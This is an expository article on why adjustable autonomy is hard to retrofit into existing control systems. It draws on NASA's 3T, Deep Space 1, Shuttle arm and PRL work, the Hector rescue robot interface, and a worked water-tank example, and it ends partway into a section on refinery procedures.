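# Why adjustable autonomy is hard to add to an existing control system

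## What adjustable autonomy asks of a control system

A system with adjustable autonomy can move between several levels of autonomy while it is running. The level of autonomy is how much of a task, and which parts of the system, the machine controls without a person at a given moment. For example, a planetary rover might drive itself across a plain, then have a scientist steer it around an interesting rock, while its software manages the batteries throughout. A person, another system or the machine's own software can change the level. Some researchers use the terms "variable autonomy" or "sliding autonomy" instead.

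Most control systems do not have adjustable autonomy. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues observed in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (1998) that engineers typically fix the level of autonomy when they design a system. In many systems, the user has to choose between an autonomous mode and a manual mode. Adding levels between those two later means retrofitting a system whose designers did not plan for them.

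The case for adjustable autonomy is mostly practical. Dorais and colleagues, who worked at two NASA centres, had a crewed Mars mission in mind. A radio signal to Mars and back can take 40 minutes, which is too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover on a lengthy mission. But the rovers of the time were far from able to follow an order to go out for ten days and find interesting samples. A controller is also simpler to design if a human can help when needed than if it must handle everything alone. And someone has to take part of the system out of automatic control for a while to calibrate the sensors. Later experiments support the general idea, at least for driving robots. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, found that operators who could switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation during a task did better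 than operators with a single mode.

### What a level measures

Dorais and colleagues gave four things that "level" can refer to, with a rover as the example for each:

- How complex the commands are. Finding evidence of layering in a rock takes more autonomy than driving straight for 10 metres.
- How many subsystems the machine controls. A rover that runs its wheels and its science instruments is at a higher level than one that runs only the wheels.
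- When the machine overrides a person. A rover whose software blocks a harmful command, or recovers from a mechanical fault automatically, is at a higher level than one without such safeguards.
- How long the machine runs without help. A year takes more than a day.

These four measures of autonomy can vary independently. A household thermostat can run untouched for years, so it is highly autonomous if measured by duration, but it switches only one heater by one rule. Anyone asking to "raise the level" therefore has to say which level. The choice matters for a retrofit because the four make very different demands. Running unattended for longer may require better fault recovery but no new way for a person to intervene. Changing, during operation, how many subsystems the machine controls requires software that can release one subsystem while still running the others, which a program written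 as a single piece may be unable to do.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that the autonomy of an AI agent, meaning software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, is a design decision separate from the agent's capability. In this account, developers can set the same agent, with the same model and tools, at any of five levels. The levels are named after the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, whereas a consultant may only be able to pause the agent, comment and request changes. If developers fix an agent at one of these levels, its autonomy is not adjustable, even if they chose the level well.

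### How person and machine divide the work

Several arrangements lie between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything, and writers use the names for them loosely.

In teleoperation a person controls every movement of the machine from a distance. Under supervision the machine does nearly all the work while a person watches and can stop or correct it. In traded control the two take turns, each with full control of part of the task. A robot does the routine steps, and a person takes over for a difficult one and then hands control back. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues placed these three on a scale of five modes in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997). The other two are guided control, where a human steers throughout and the robot helps with something such as obstacle avoidance, and teaming, where the robot receives goals just as the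 human members of the team do.

Shared control means that a person and a machine act on the same system at the same time. Chiou and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean mixing two inputs. If an operator sets a pump to 8 litres a minute while the automatic controller sets it to 4, and the two inputs have equal weight, the pump delivers 6. In the wider sense, an astronaut who works the rover's camera while the software drives is also sharing control, although no inputs are mixed. The two arrangements need different designs, because mixing requires a point in the software where two signals for one device are combined, while dividing the tasks requires a camera that can be controlled separately from the wheels.

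### One command through three layers

Where a person can step in depends on how the designers built the controller. Many robot controllers have three layers. 3T (for "three tiers"), which NASA's Johnson Space Center developed with the company TRACLabs in the 1990s, is the most important of these for the early history of adjustable autonomy. Its bottom layer consists of skills, small control loops that work directly on the hardware, such as one that adjusts a flow of acid or base to hold a pH value. The middle layer, the sequencer, chooses and orders the steps of a task and reacts when a step fails. The top layer, the planner, works out which tasks will reach a goal with the time and resources available.

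An invented example helps explain how the layers communicate. A water tank has a target level of 60 litres. Water flows out at a steady 3 litres a minute, a pump can push in up to 10 litres a minute through an inlet valve, and a heater warms the water. Suppose for now that the tank has a three-layer controller and holds 25 litres of cold water, and that someone enters a goal of 60 litres at 40 degrees by eight o'clock.

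1. The planner turns the goal into tasks in order of time, filling first and then heating. With the pump at its maximum the tank gains 7 litres a minute, so the missing 35 litres will take five minutes.
2. When the time comes, the planner passes the filling task to the sequencer, which breaks it into small actions: open the inlet valve, confirm that it has opened, start the level skill with a target of 60.
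3. The level skill reads the sensor over and over and sets the pump. It calls for 10 litres a minute while the tank is short and drops to 3 once the level reaches 60, to match the outflow.
4. A monitor reports to the sequencer that the level has reached 60. The sequencer marks the task as complete, the planner's record changes accordingly, and heating can begin.

If the monitor's report does not arrive in the time allowed, the sequencer tries something else. In an example from Dorais and colleagues, a chamber stays cold after the sequencer switches on a heater, so the sequencer switches on a second one. The tank has only one heater, so the sequencer would have to pass the failure to the planner or a person.

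A person can also intervene at each layer. Kortenkamp and colleagues matched their five arrangements to the layers of 3T. A teammate gives goals to the planner. A supervisor rearranges or stops tasks in the sequencer, and a person who guides the robot sends commands to its skills. Traded control needs access to both the sequencer and the skills. Teleoperation bypasses all three layers and drives the motors directly. Kortenkamp and colleagues also kept the skills that act separate from those that monitor, so that monitoring could continue while a human had the controls. Dorais and colleagues describe a 3T controller that let a human stand in for each layer. NASA used it in a life-support test in 1997.

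A layered design does not provide any of this by itself, though. A program can have three cleanly separated layers and still allow no outside control except starting it.

### Levels planned from the start: Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1 was a NASA spacecraft for trying out new technology, and its designers planned several levels before it flew. Part of its software, the Remote Agent, combined a mission manager that held the long-term goals, a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a component that diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. Writing before the launch, which NASA had scheduled for October 1998, Dorais and colleagues listed four ways of controlling it:

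- Ground controllers send traditional command sequences and run the spacecraft entirely from Earth.
- Ground controllers send conditional sequences, whose steps depend on what happens, and the software on board makes repairs from its model as needed.
- The spacecraft carries out a plan autonomously and executes various commands from the ground at the same time.
- The spacecraft operates with no ground interaction and generates its own plans.

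A system with a simple switch between manual and automatic has only rough equivalents of full ground control and full autonomy. A mode that combines an onboard plan with live ground commands is probably the hardest to add later. A command from Earth may require power that the plan has already allocated to something else, so the software that accepts the command has to take the plan into account. On Deep Space 1, the executive could handle this because it already managed resources during execution. The Remote Agent was also scheduled to control the spacecraft for only two periods, one of 12 hours and one of six days, so ordinary ground control had to remain available before and after each.

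### Two places to start from

Retrofits begin from one of two kinds of system, and what is missing differs.

One is the closed autonomous system, which Dorais and colleagues called a "black box". It executes prewritten commands and, if it registers people at all, generally treats them as objects. The machine control is complete, but a person has no way to intervene at any layer.

The other is the teleoperated system, where a person can command everything and no software can take over a step. Often it also lacks the sensing that software would need. A human operator can see from a camera picture that the bolt is in place, but a program needs a measurement. Kortenkamp and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem in their simulated space station. When a device's electrical switch was out of order and a human had to throw a manual one, the usual signal could not confirm the action, and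 the robot might need a camera pointed at the human instead.

Software for operating the space shuttle's robot arm autonomously was demonstrated on a simulator well before the real arm could take commands from a machine. In the mid-1990s NASA engineers used 3T to track astronauts as they operated the arm. They wrote extra monitoring routines that searched the shuttle's telemetry for signs that the crew had begun each procedure, and ran the software on the ground during parts of two flights, in November 1996 and February 1997. According to Dorais and colleagues, it kept track of the crew even when data dropped out or the crew skipped a procedure. In the spring of 1997 astronauts saw it handle teleoperated, semi-autonomous and autonomous operation on a simulator. They liked it, but the shuttle's onboard electronics would not support autonomous operation until an upgrade that was still some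 time away, so they asked the engineers to develop the teleoperation interface instead.

Some systems are teleoperated only because their users choose to run them that way. Chiou and colleagues report that the robots sent into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the 2011 accident had various autonomous capabilities, but their users relied on pure teleoperation because they did not trust those capabilities. Chiou and colleagues also wrote that, as of 2021, robots in disaster response and nuclear decommissioning were still mostly teleoperated, partly because the sites are so disordered and partly because high-consequence industries are conservative. An engineer who starts from such a robot may find that it already has autonomous control, but that its users still need a lot of persuading to use it.

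### Three conditions for a retrofit

A single closed program could replace the layered controller on the water tank. The hardware, the 60-litre target and the outflow would stay the same. The program would read the level and temperature and run the pump, valve and heater. An operator could only start and stop it.

Suppose the operator wants to run the pump by hand for ten minutes because a bearing sounds wrong, while keeping the water warm. Stopping the program turns off both the heater and the pump, and with 3 litres a minute still flowing out, a tank at its target level empties in 20 minutes. To let the operator control the pump while the program keeps heating the water, the retrofit has to meet three conditions.

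The pump must be a commandable subsystem, that is, a part which accepts commands on its own while the rest keeps running.

Adjustable autonomy requires more than one task path. A task path is a sequence of steps, each assigned to a person or a machine, that achieves the goal. If the only way to fill a tank is for the program to run the pump, the operator has no step to take over. In a second path, the operator might fill the tank with a hose while the program monitors the level and then continues with the heating.

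The operator must also be able to see the program's goals, its current step, what it expects to happen next and its model of the world. Suppose the level reads 52 litres and the pump is not running. The program may be waiting for the valve to open, it may have a bad sensor reading, or it may have crashed. Without knowing which, the operator cannot tell whether to step in.

Parts of this list date from the 1990s. Based on their first trials, Kortenkamp and colleagues drew up requirements for the sequencer. These included letting a user change the level of autonomy in the middle of a sequence, detecting its own failures, having methods for requesting human intervention, and accepting human corrections about the state of the world. The requirements cover alternative task paths fairly well, but they deal less with whether the underlying hardware accepts separate commands, perhaps because 3T's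 skills already provided that.

*Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) deals more directly with visible state and separate command. It describes 3T software that ran air and water recovery equipment at Johnson Space Center. To let people work with the software, its developers had to make it export its actions and its assessments of the situation, and adapt its control strategies so that the level of autonomy could change. Their engineers could then suspend anything from a single procedure to all automatic commands for a subsystem. These changes to the software's internals were needed even though the controller was layered and the people modifying it had built it, whereas the tank's operator has a closed program with no command for the pump.

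## Taking command of one part while the rest keeps running

Running the pump by hand for ten minutes while the water stays warm is a small request from the tank's operator, but the engineer has to do four things to make it possible. The engineer has to give the operator's command a route to the pump and define a pump command that makes sense apart from the rest of the program. The engineer also has to set a rule for which command takes effect when the operator and the program set different rates, and work out how a change at the pump affects the heater and anything else that depends on the pump.

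Operators can take command of very small parts of a system if its designers plan for it. Dorais and colleagues describe IpexT, a 1990s prototype that managed satellite communications autonomously in normal circumstances. Its operators could take over positioning a satellite beam, setting the bandwidth for one region, or setting the priority and quality of a single call.

### What a separate command needs

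A route can be physical or run through software. A hand switch on the pump's motor still works when the program has crashed. A software route can carry a number as well as on and off, but it fails if any computer or network link along it fails. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2025) describes an operator interface for rescue robots that has both kinds of route for its emergency stop. The on-screen stop button sends its message over the ordinary network, so the paper recommends it only for non-critical situations. The hardware stops report their state to the same software but act independently of it. On the tank, the only wire to the pump's motor comes from the program's computer. The engineer can either run a second wire or find a place inside the program where an operator's number can enter.

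A route for the operator's commands is not much use without a suitable command to send. Suppose the program works in phases. In the filling phase it opens the inlet valve, runs the pump at 10 litres a minute and leaves the heater off. In the holding phase it keeps the valve open, slows the pump to 3 litres a minute and controls the heater. An operator who can choose the phase still cannot run the pump at 5 with the heater on, because no phase combines the two. The engineer has to write a new command that sets only the pump's rate, and this command needs its own safeguards. In the original program the valve was always open before the pump started because the steps came in that order. A pump command that an operator can send at any time has to check the valve first, or the pump may push against a closed pipe.

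The program also uses its own command to set the same pump's rate every second. If the operator enters 5 litres a minute, the program sets it back to 3 within a second. By then the pump has delivered at most 33 millilitres of extra water. Sending the operator's value ten times a second does not solve the problem, because the pump would run mostly at 5 but still drop to 3 for a moment every second. These changes in speed would be bad for a bearing that already sounds wrong.

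Blocking the program's commands to the pump works better, but the program still has its target of 60 litres and still controls the valve. If the operator's 5 litres a minute raise the level above the target, the program may close the valve to bring it down. So the rule about conflicts has to cover every device the program can use to counteract the operator. In NASA's 1997 life-support test, manual commands went through the autonomous software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. According to Dorais and colleagues, an engineer could turn off automatic control of just the oxygen transfer or just the carbon dioxide transfer and rearrange the gas flow by hand.

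The effects on other parts are easy to underestimate, even in a system as simple as a tank. With 5 litres a minute coming in and 3 going out, the tank gains 2 litres a minute. If it can hold 75 litres, it overflows after seven and a half minutes, before the operator's ten minutes are up. Warming 3 litres a minute from 10 to 40 degrees takes about 6.3 kilowatts, and warming 5 litres takes about 10.5. An 8-kilowatt heater can't supply that, so the water cools towards 33 degrees although nobody has touched the heater. Turning the pump off creates a different danger, because if it takes 40 litres to cover the heating element, the element is exposed in under seven minutes.

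The original program contains none of this, because it never ran the pump at 5 with the heater on. Someone has to work it out during the retrofit, which is a big job in a larger plant. The water recovery equipment that Schreckenghost and colleagues automated had four connected subsystems. Microbes cleaned the waste water, a high-pressure filter separated out a salty brine, an evaporator recovered more water from the brine, and a last stage purified the water from both the filter and the evaporator. Stopping the filter by hand would also cut off the supply to the two stages after it. Parts with no pipe between them can still depend on the same power supply. Dorais and colleagues contrasted a house, where the furnace and the water heater can run at the same time, with a Mars base, where using energy for one purpose may leave too little for another.

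### Settling conflicting commands

A fixed order of priority is the easiest rule to add from outside, because nothing inside the program has to change. A small selector between the program's computer and the pump receives the program's rate and the operator's, and passes on the operator's whenever there is one. But some automatic protections should rank above the operator. Dorais and colleagues wanted a rover's software to prevent a crew member from accidentally draining the batteries or overturning the rover, even when that person had more direct control. On the tank, a cut-off for high water should rank above the operator, and the operator above the program. A manual command also needs an expiry time, because otherwise a rate that the operator set at noon and then forgot would still block the program at midnight. The rate may also jump when control returns to the program, because the program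 keeps calculating as if the pump were following its commands.

Locking stops the program from sending certain commands. NASA's life-support engineers suspended automatic control this way before issuing manual commands, either for maintenance, such as calibrating sensors, or for safety, such as preventing the software from injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while people were inside. According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, the software kept monitoring, so it could still detect warning conditions and register the changes people made by hand.

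The difficulty is choosing how much to lock. If the tank's operator locks only the routine that holds the level, a separate routine for flushing the pipes may still start the pump. If the operator locks every routine, heating stops too and the water goes cold. A program written as a single piece has no separate routines to lock, so the program itself has to be changed before this method can be used.

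A gatekeeper is a single piece of software that receives every command and decides what reaches the hardware. Schreckenghost and colleagues designed one for cases where several people in different places might command the same equipment. It would resolve conflicts between people, check their authority to issue commands, and reconfigure the automation and the displays when control changed between automatic and manual. Since manual commands would pass through the same software, it could also report them to the automation. In 2002, their prototype had services for notifying people, tracking their tasks and locating them, but the work on coordinating commands was only preliminary.

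A gatekeeper on an old system works only if nothing bypasses it. A technician can bypass it by turning a hand valve on the tank's inlet pipe, and the original program bypasses it as long as it is wired directly to the pump.

### Blending two commands

Priority, locks and gatekeepers normally let one command through and hold the other back. Blending combines the two:

u = a·u_person + (1 − a)·u_machine

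Here u is the command that reaches the device, u_person and u_machine are the two inputs, and a is the person's share of control, from 0 (the machine has full control) to 1 (the person does). If the person's input for the pump is 8 litres a minute and the machine's is 4, then a = 0.75 gives 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 litres a minute, and a = 0.25 gives 5.

These figures hold only for a moment, because the program reacts to the water level. Suppose the operator stays at 8 while the program lowers its own rate until the level is steady, which happens when the pump delivers 3. With a = 0.25, the program ends up at about 1.33, since 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1.33 = 3, and the operator's input has no lasting effect on the flow. With a = 0.5, the pump delivers 4 even if the program's rate falls to zero, so the tank gains a litre a minute until it overflows. An engineer who picks 0.5 as an even split may not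 expect that. The program can cancel out the operator's input and hold the level only if a is at most 3/8.

Blending can also turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose a rover is heading for a rock that it can clear by turning at least 20 degrees to either side. The driver steers 30 degrees left and the software steers 30 degrees right. Either turn would clear the rock, but blending them with equal weights sends the rover straight into it. If a is the driver's weight and right is positive, the blended angle is 30 × (1 − 2a) degrees, so the rover clears the rock only if one of the two commands gets at least 5/6 of the weight.

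Averaging fails here because the safe angles form two separate ranges with the rock in between. Checking the driver's and the software's inputs separately would not have prevented the collision, so the blended command needs its own check before it reaches the wheels. Averaging causes less trouble on the pump, where any rate between two safe rates is normally safe. Some commands, such as "open" and "closed" for a valve, have no average.

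Blending is attractive despite these problems because it can provide levels of autonomy between two fixed modes. Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco built a robot system on this idea, which they described in *Blending Human and Robot Inputs for Sliding Scale Autonomy* (2005). Most robots of the time that had more than one level of autonomy had a few discrete levels, and the user or the robot could only switch between them. Desai and Yanco's system made it possible to create new levels and change them while the robot was running. It is easy to see how this works for a quantity such as speed. If the driver's command is 1 metre per second and the software's is 0.4, moving *a* from 1 to 0 takes the robot from teleoperation to autonomous driving through every speed in between.

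A retrofit has to convert the two inputs to the same units before they reach the motor. It also needs a way to choose the value of a, and engineers have no standard method for this. Robinson (2021), in a thesis on sliding-scale autonomy, observed that descriptions of shared and traded control are often highly abstract and leave the details to the designer. The result is often an ad hoc mechanism whose guarantees, if any, apply only to that system. Robinson proposed two quantitative models for setting the level.

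### The Space Shuttle's arm: monitoring without command

In the 1990s, NASA engineers built an assistant for the Space Shuttle's robot arm that could follow most of what the arm did but could not move it. Astronauts controlled the fifty-foot, six-jointed arm from the aft flight deck with two hand controllers and a set of switch panels. *Using a Robot Control Architecture to Automate Space Shuttle Operations* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Whitney, 1997) describes in detail the assistant's first version, which used the two lower layers of 3T, the sequencer and the skills.

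Every item of Shuttle data had an identifier. A program subscribed to the identifiers it needed to read, and controlled hardware by publishing that hardware's identifiers. NASA's simulator of the arm used the same identifiers as the real one, so the assistant could connect to either in the same way. The engineers could use the simulator to experiment with autonomous control of the arm. During a flight, Mission Control published the Shuttle's data for authorised computers on the ground, and the assistant could only read it.

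The assistant was still useful because 3T kept the skills that act separate from those that monitor. Where the assistant could not control the arm, a request to the operator replaced the acting skills, and the monitoring skills did not change.

In one routine check before using the arm, for example, the crew drives each of its six joints in both directions to confirm that it responds. In autonomous mode, the software picks a joint and a direction, drives the joint, and waits up to 15 seconds for the correct response. In teleoperated mode, it tells the astronaut how many joints are left to test. The astronaut moves any of them, and the same monitoring skill identifies which joint moved and whether it moved properly. Each basic step had its own autonomy setting, including an intermediate one in which the software asked the user every time. The procedures above these basic steps did not change,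 apart from a general function for sending messages to the user.

Several of the same engineers were still working on gradual automation a decade later. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) describes technology for increasing automation incrementally without compromising human safety.

The first version of the arm assistant had 35 procedures and 75 skills, and took about two months and five staff months of work to build. That was quick, but the simulator and data service already existed, and 3T was a mature system with documentation and example code.

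Its first real test was STS-80, a 17-day flight in November 1996 on which the crew used the arm to deploy and retrieve two spacecraft, the Wake Shield and the SPAS satellite. The crew did not know about the assistant. The engineers ran it from a building outside Mission Control, with no contact with the astronauts, and at first they watched the switch settings themselves to tell when work with the arm was about to begin. Later in the flight they automated this too. The assistant followed five checkout procedures, with mixed results:

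- It followed the switch to primary power without difficulty.
- In the test of single joints, it reported every joint as stalled. Its identifiers did not match those of Mission Control, so it was reading zeros for the joints' speeds. Halfway through, the data dropped out, and by the time they returned the crew had moved on to another procedure.
- In the test on backup power, it followed the change to backup power and back again. In between, the Shuttle sent less data, so the assistant waited.
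- In the test that drives the joints directly from the power supply, the crew left out the official checks of the brakes. The assistant timed out on them and then caught up with the crew.
- In the test of the hand controllers, the crew moved the controllers faster than the official procedure called for. The assistant stopped with an error after three axes.

Bonasso and colleagues count all of these except the hand-controller test as successes. This is fair if the aim was to keep in step with the crew, but the assistant did not verify every step, and it missed the end of the single-joint test. They attribute the failed test to a design mistake. Because the hand controllers had no arm to move, they went through their positions 5 to 10 times faster than the joints did in the corresponding tests, and the sequencer layer was too slow to track them. On STS-82 in February 1997, the crew followed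 the official procedure more closely, and the assistant tracked the hand-controller test to the end.

The assistant also tracked work that its developers had not originally planned for. During STS-80, they wrote a procedure in a few days for following the arm while it carried a payload. Using this procedure and the planned positions of the two spacecraft, the assistant tracked both retrievals. It reported that two of the arm's joints were responding sluggishly, and a separate display of the data confirmed this.

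In simulator demonstrations in spring 1997, the assistant guided checkouts, monitored payload handling and dealt with abnormal situations. The Shuttle's avionics could not accept the software's commands, so the astronauts then asked for a teleoperation interface, which took a year to develop. In spring 1998 the engineers began demonstrating it in training sessions, with a display of the assistant's task list, the expected switch and mode settings, and a three-dimensional picture of the Shuttle and the arm. Dorais and colleagues report that the crew praised the combination and thought it would also suit space station assembly. By then the engineers were running the complete checkout in mission simulations to prepare for two flights that winter.

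The assistant had suitable commands and a setting for the level of autonomy at every basic step, but it had no way to send commands to the real arm. More work on the assistant could not have solved this, because commanding the arm required a change to the Shuttle. Reading the data required only a copy of what the Shuttle already sent to the ground.

The engineers who ran NASA's water recovery equipment from 2001 to 2002 had a milder version of the same problem. They could check on it from their offices, which the engineer in charge did three or four times a day, but someone had to go to the laboratory to deal with a fault. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that there was little money for the remote software, and that the engineers soon asked for more remote interaction than the developers had the resources to build. In the earlier air-recovery test, the obstacle was the approved test procedure,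 which allowed monitoring and control only from the control room.

### Hector: changes that halt the mission

Hector's robots accept commands from a machine, but an operator can change only certain things about an autonomous mission without halting it. Fabian and von Stryk's group at the Technical University of Darmstadt has used the interface with wheeled, tracked and walking robots. They first presented this version at a conference in 2023, so they describe the interface as it was then.

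An operator can drive the robot or move its arm directly with a gamepad, or give it a single action to carry out autonomously, such as going to a point on the map. Operators often combine the two. For example, the software positions the arm to point its camera at an object, and the operator then takes over for the delicate work.

The gamepad controls both the driving and the arm, depending on its mode. Several times, an operator believed that the gamepad was controlling the arm when it was set to driving, and the robot had minor collisions. The developers added a separate mode for working with the arm, which changes the colours of the whole interface. This makes the mode easier to see, but the same thumb movement still drives the robot in one mode and moves the arm in another. Separate controls for the wheels and the arm would remove the ambiguity, although the operator would have more equipment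 to handle.

During an autonomous mission the operator supervises. The interface shows the planned route and the list of tasks, and the operator can pause or stop the mission, skip the current task, or go back to the previous one. The operator can also adjust the parameters of the autonomous behaviour that the developers chose to include in a settings panel. But to change the mission, or to make the robot act in a way that its current behaviour does not support, the operator has to halt execution. Suppose a robot is mapping a building and the operator wants the arm's camera to inspect a gauge while the wheels keep going. Unless the mapping behaviour allows for this, the robot has to interrupt the mapping, even though the arm and the wheels use different motors.

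That limitation may be acceptable for a rescue robot. Fabian and von Stryk's group used this interface or its predecessors to win an oil and gas inspection challenge in 2017 and a plant disaster challenge in Japan in 2018. On fairly level ground, a robot that stops usually stays where it is, so its operator can take time to decide what to do. The water tank, by contrast, keeps losing 3 litres a minute when its program stops.

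## Having more than one way to do the task

The new pump command lets the tank's operator run the pump at any rate while the program keeps the water warm. But if the operator wants to fill the tank by hand and leave only the heating to the program, the program must also be able to start from a tank that someone else has filled.

A program that works by the clock can't do that. Suppose it runs the pump at 10 litres a minute for five minutes, which takes the tank from 25 litres to 60 allowing for outflow, and then turns on the heater. If the operator brings the level to 50 litres with a hose and starts the program to do the rest, it still begins with five minutes of pumping, because it has only one way to do the task. The tank holds 75 litres, so it overflows after about three and a half minutes, even though every device accepted its commands.

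A fixed script like this can be good engineering. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, considered it acceptable for a robot to follow a plan without checking the effects, as long as the task is simple and the surroundings are carefully engineered. A factory robot can pick up a thousand parts with the same movement because a fixture holds each part in the same place. But adjustable autonomy lets people take over some of the steps, and people don't put a part down in exactly the same place every time. This makes the surroundings less predictable, so the script may no longer be good enough.

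### Several methods for one goal

The sequencer in 3T organised its steps differently, using reactive action packages (RAPs), which Firby (1987) proposed in *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*. A RAP is a unit of software that pursues one goal while the machine is running, in competition with many other RAPs. It typically has a test for whether it has reached its goal and several methods for getting there.

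If the tank had a backup pump, a RAP for the goal of 60 litres could work like this:

1. The sequencer reads the level. If the tank already holds 60 litres, the RAP is finished and no pump starts.
2. Otherwise the sequencer picks a method whose conditions hold. The main pump needs an open inlet valve, and nobody may have locked the pump.
3. It starts the level skill and a monitor, and waits for the monitor to report 60 litres.
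4. If the report does not arrive in time, it stops the main pump, reads the level again and tries the backup pump.
5. If that fails too, it asks a person to fill the tank with the hose. The same monitor watches the level.

This RAP tests the water level, so it doesn't matter who or what raised it. If an operator fills the tank before the RAP starts, that step is already done and heating can begin.

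An engineer can easily adjust autonomy when the system treats having a person do the task as one more method. In the procedure software that Schreckenghost and colleagues described in 2008, every RAP that acted directly on the equipment had a manual method and an automatic one. A setting in the computer's memory determined which one the sequencer used.

Each method needs its own time limit. The main pump can fill the tank in five minutes, but a hose that delivers 5 litres a minute takes seventeen and a half. If the engineer sets an eight-minute limit for the pump and applies it to every method, the sequencer will report that the person has failed before the hose has delivered half the water the tank needs.

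### Counting the allocations

Splitting a script into segments creates more ways to divide a task between a person and the machine. If a task has six steps and either of them can do each step, there are 2^6 = 64 ways to allocate the work. If the machine's version is a script that can only run as a whole, there are only 2, since either the machine or the person does everything. Splitting the script at two points gives three segments and 2^3 = 8 allocations. Each further split doubles the number.

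The picture changes if only a person can do one of the steps, such as turning a valve that has no motor:

| How the machine's software can run | Either party can do every step | Only a person can do one step |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate steps | 64 | 32 |
| Three segments | 8 | 4 |
| One whole script | 2 | 1 |

If the task is split into six separate steps, the person has to turn the valve, but either the person or the machine can do each of the other five. If it is split into three segments of two steps each, the person also has to do the other step in the valve's segment, even though the machine could have done it. If the task is a single script, the person has to do everything. Changing the software can't let the machine turn the valve, because the valve has no motor. Hardware can also tie steps together. If a part has to be held in place and then fastened without letting go, the same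 party has to do both steps, and that alone reduces the 64 ways to assign the six steps to 32.

These numbers are upper limits, and most of the 64 allocations are not very useful. Only 2 involve no handover between person and machine, 10 involve exactly one, and the other 52 involve two or more. For a retrofit on a small budget, one opening at a point where operators want to step in may be more useful than several elsewhere. On the tank, an opening between filling and heating makes the arrangement with the hose possible.

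Each opening also needs a stated condition for entering safely. For example, the tank must hold at least 40 litres before the heater starts, or the heating element will be exposed. The original program did not need to check this because it always filled the tank first. Now that someone else may have filled the tank, the program has to measure the level before it turns on the heater.

### NASA's procedures for people and computers

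Splitting an existing script into steps is easier if someone has already written the steps down. In the 2000s NASA had tens of thousands of written procedures for the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, some of them tens of pages long. People read them on one display and entered the commands on another. In *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost described the Procedure Representation Language (PRL), a format that let a person, a computer or both carry out the same procedure.

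A PRL procedure consists of steps, and a step consists of blocks of instructions. The software can branch from one step to another but can't jump into the middle of a step, so the author's division into steps limits where it can change course. Authors can attach five kinds of condition to a procedure or any of its parts. Heating the tank gives an example of each:

- The software waits until the start condition is true. (The level has reached 60 litres.)
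- It then checks the precondition, and exits with a failure if this is false. (The heater has power.)
- The invariant must stay true throughout. (The level is above 40 litres.)
- The work is finished as soon as the end condition is true. (The water has reached 40 degrees.)
- The software checks the postcondition afterwards, and records a failure if this is false. (The heater reports no fault.)

PRL also has two ways of checking a value. A "verify" instruction compares it with a target and fails the procedure if they don't match. An "ensure" instruction makes the same comparison but sends a command to correct the value if they don't match. "Ensure" suits a task that people and machines share. If a person has already closed a switch, the software moves on; otherwise it closes the switch.

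The written procedures lacked some of the information that PRL needed. According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, some steps are in a certain order because the equipment requires it, such as closing an isolation valve before opening a flow valve, while others are ordered only to make them easier for people to learn. The procedures did not distinguish between the two, and operators learned the difference in training. The procedures also often omitted the conditions for starting and finishing a step. An engineer who retrofits a system from its manuals should expect the same gaps and will have to ask the people who run it.

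#### Setting the level

The level of autonomy depends first on whether the procedure's author marks each instruction as manual, automated or mixed. A mixed instruction needs two methods, one for a person and one for the software. Some instructions have to stay manual because no instrument can detect their effects or because a flight rule requires a person to make the decision. Others need a response within milliseconds, which procedure software is too slow to give, so they belong in the spacecraft's own flight software.

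Within those limits, the user chooses one of three settings for an action: a person performs it ("manual"), the software performs it ("automated"), or the software asks for permission before performing it ("consent"). An instruction without a setting takes the setting of its step, and a step without one takes the setting of the whole procedure. This makes it easy to automate a long procedure but require consent for a single risky step.

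Refusing consent for a step stops the whole procedure, so a user who would rather do that step by hand has to set it to manual beforehand. A sequencer with several methods for the step could instead respond to the refusal by offering the manual one.

#### The tests

The main test used a detailed simulation of the space station's power system. A power switch tripped unexpectedly and cut off everything downstream, and the procedure had to diagnose the cause and close the switch again if this was safe. Schreckenghost and colleagues ran the procedure once with all sixteen steps set to manual and once with eight of them automated. The software carried it out correctly both times, with no change to the procedure. The second run seemed faster, mainly because nobody had to find the right display before reading a value or sending a command, but the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

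The test showed that one procedure can support more than one allocation. It did not show that the level can change during a task, because the settings changed only before each run. It also covered very few of the possible allocations, since those eight steps alone would allow 2^8 = 256 if each could be manual or automated.

The other test involved Centaur, a humanoid robot on a mobile base, which a supervisor controlled with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds. The engineers wrote 16 procedures for retrieving samples and had evaluated five by the time of publication. In one case, the software waited for the supervisor to confirm that the robot's base was available, then sent the commands to move it. The supervisor also gave the vision system coordinates from which to start tracking objects. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that the software could assist with parts of the task, but they give no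 figures for time or errors.

Station controllers normally confirm that one command has worked before sending the next. For Centaur, the engineers were exploring whether to queue several commands without waiting, to save time lost to the delay. A supervisor who wanted to take over a step would then need to know which commands were already on their way. Otherwise, the robot might carry out a command that no longer made sense.

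### A refinery that already had procedures

Oil refineries of the 1990s had a good basis for adjustable autonomy because their control systems accepted separate commands for many devices and their operators had detailed procedures for handling faults. Musliner and Krebsbach (1999), in *Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries*, describe AEGIS, which Honeywell was developing to help operators in what the industry calls abnormal situations. In a serious one, hundreds of alarms can go off within a few seconds.

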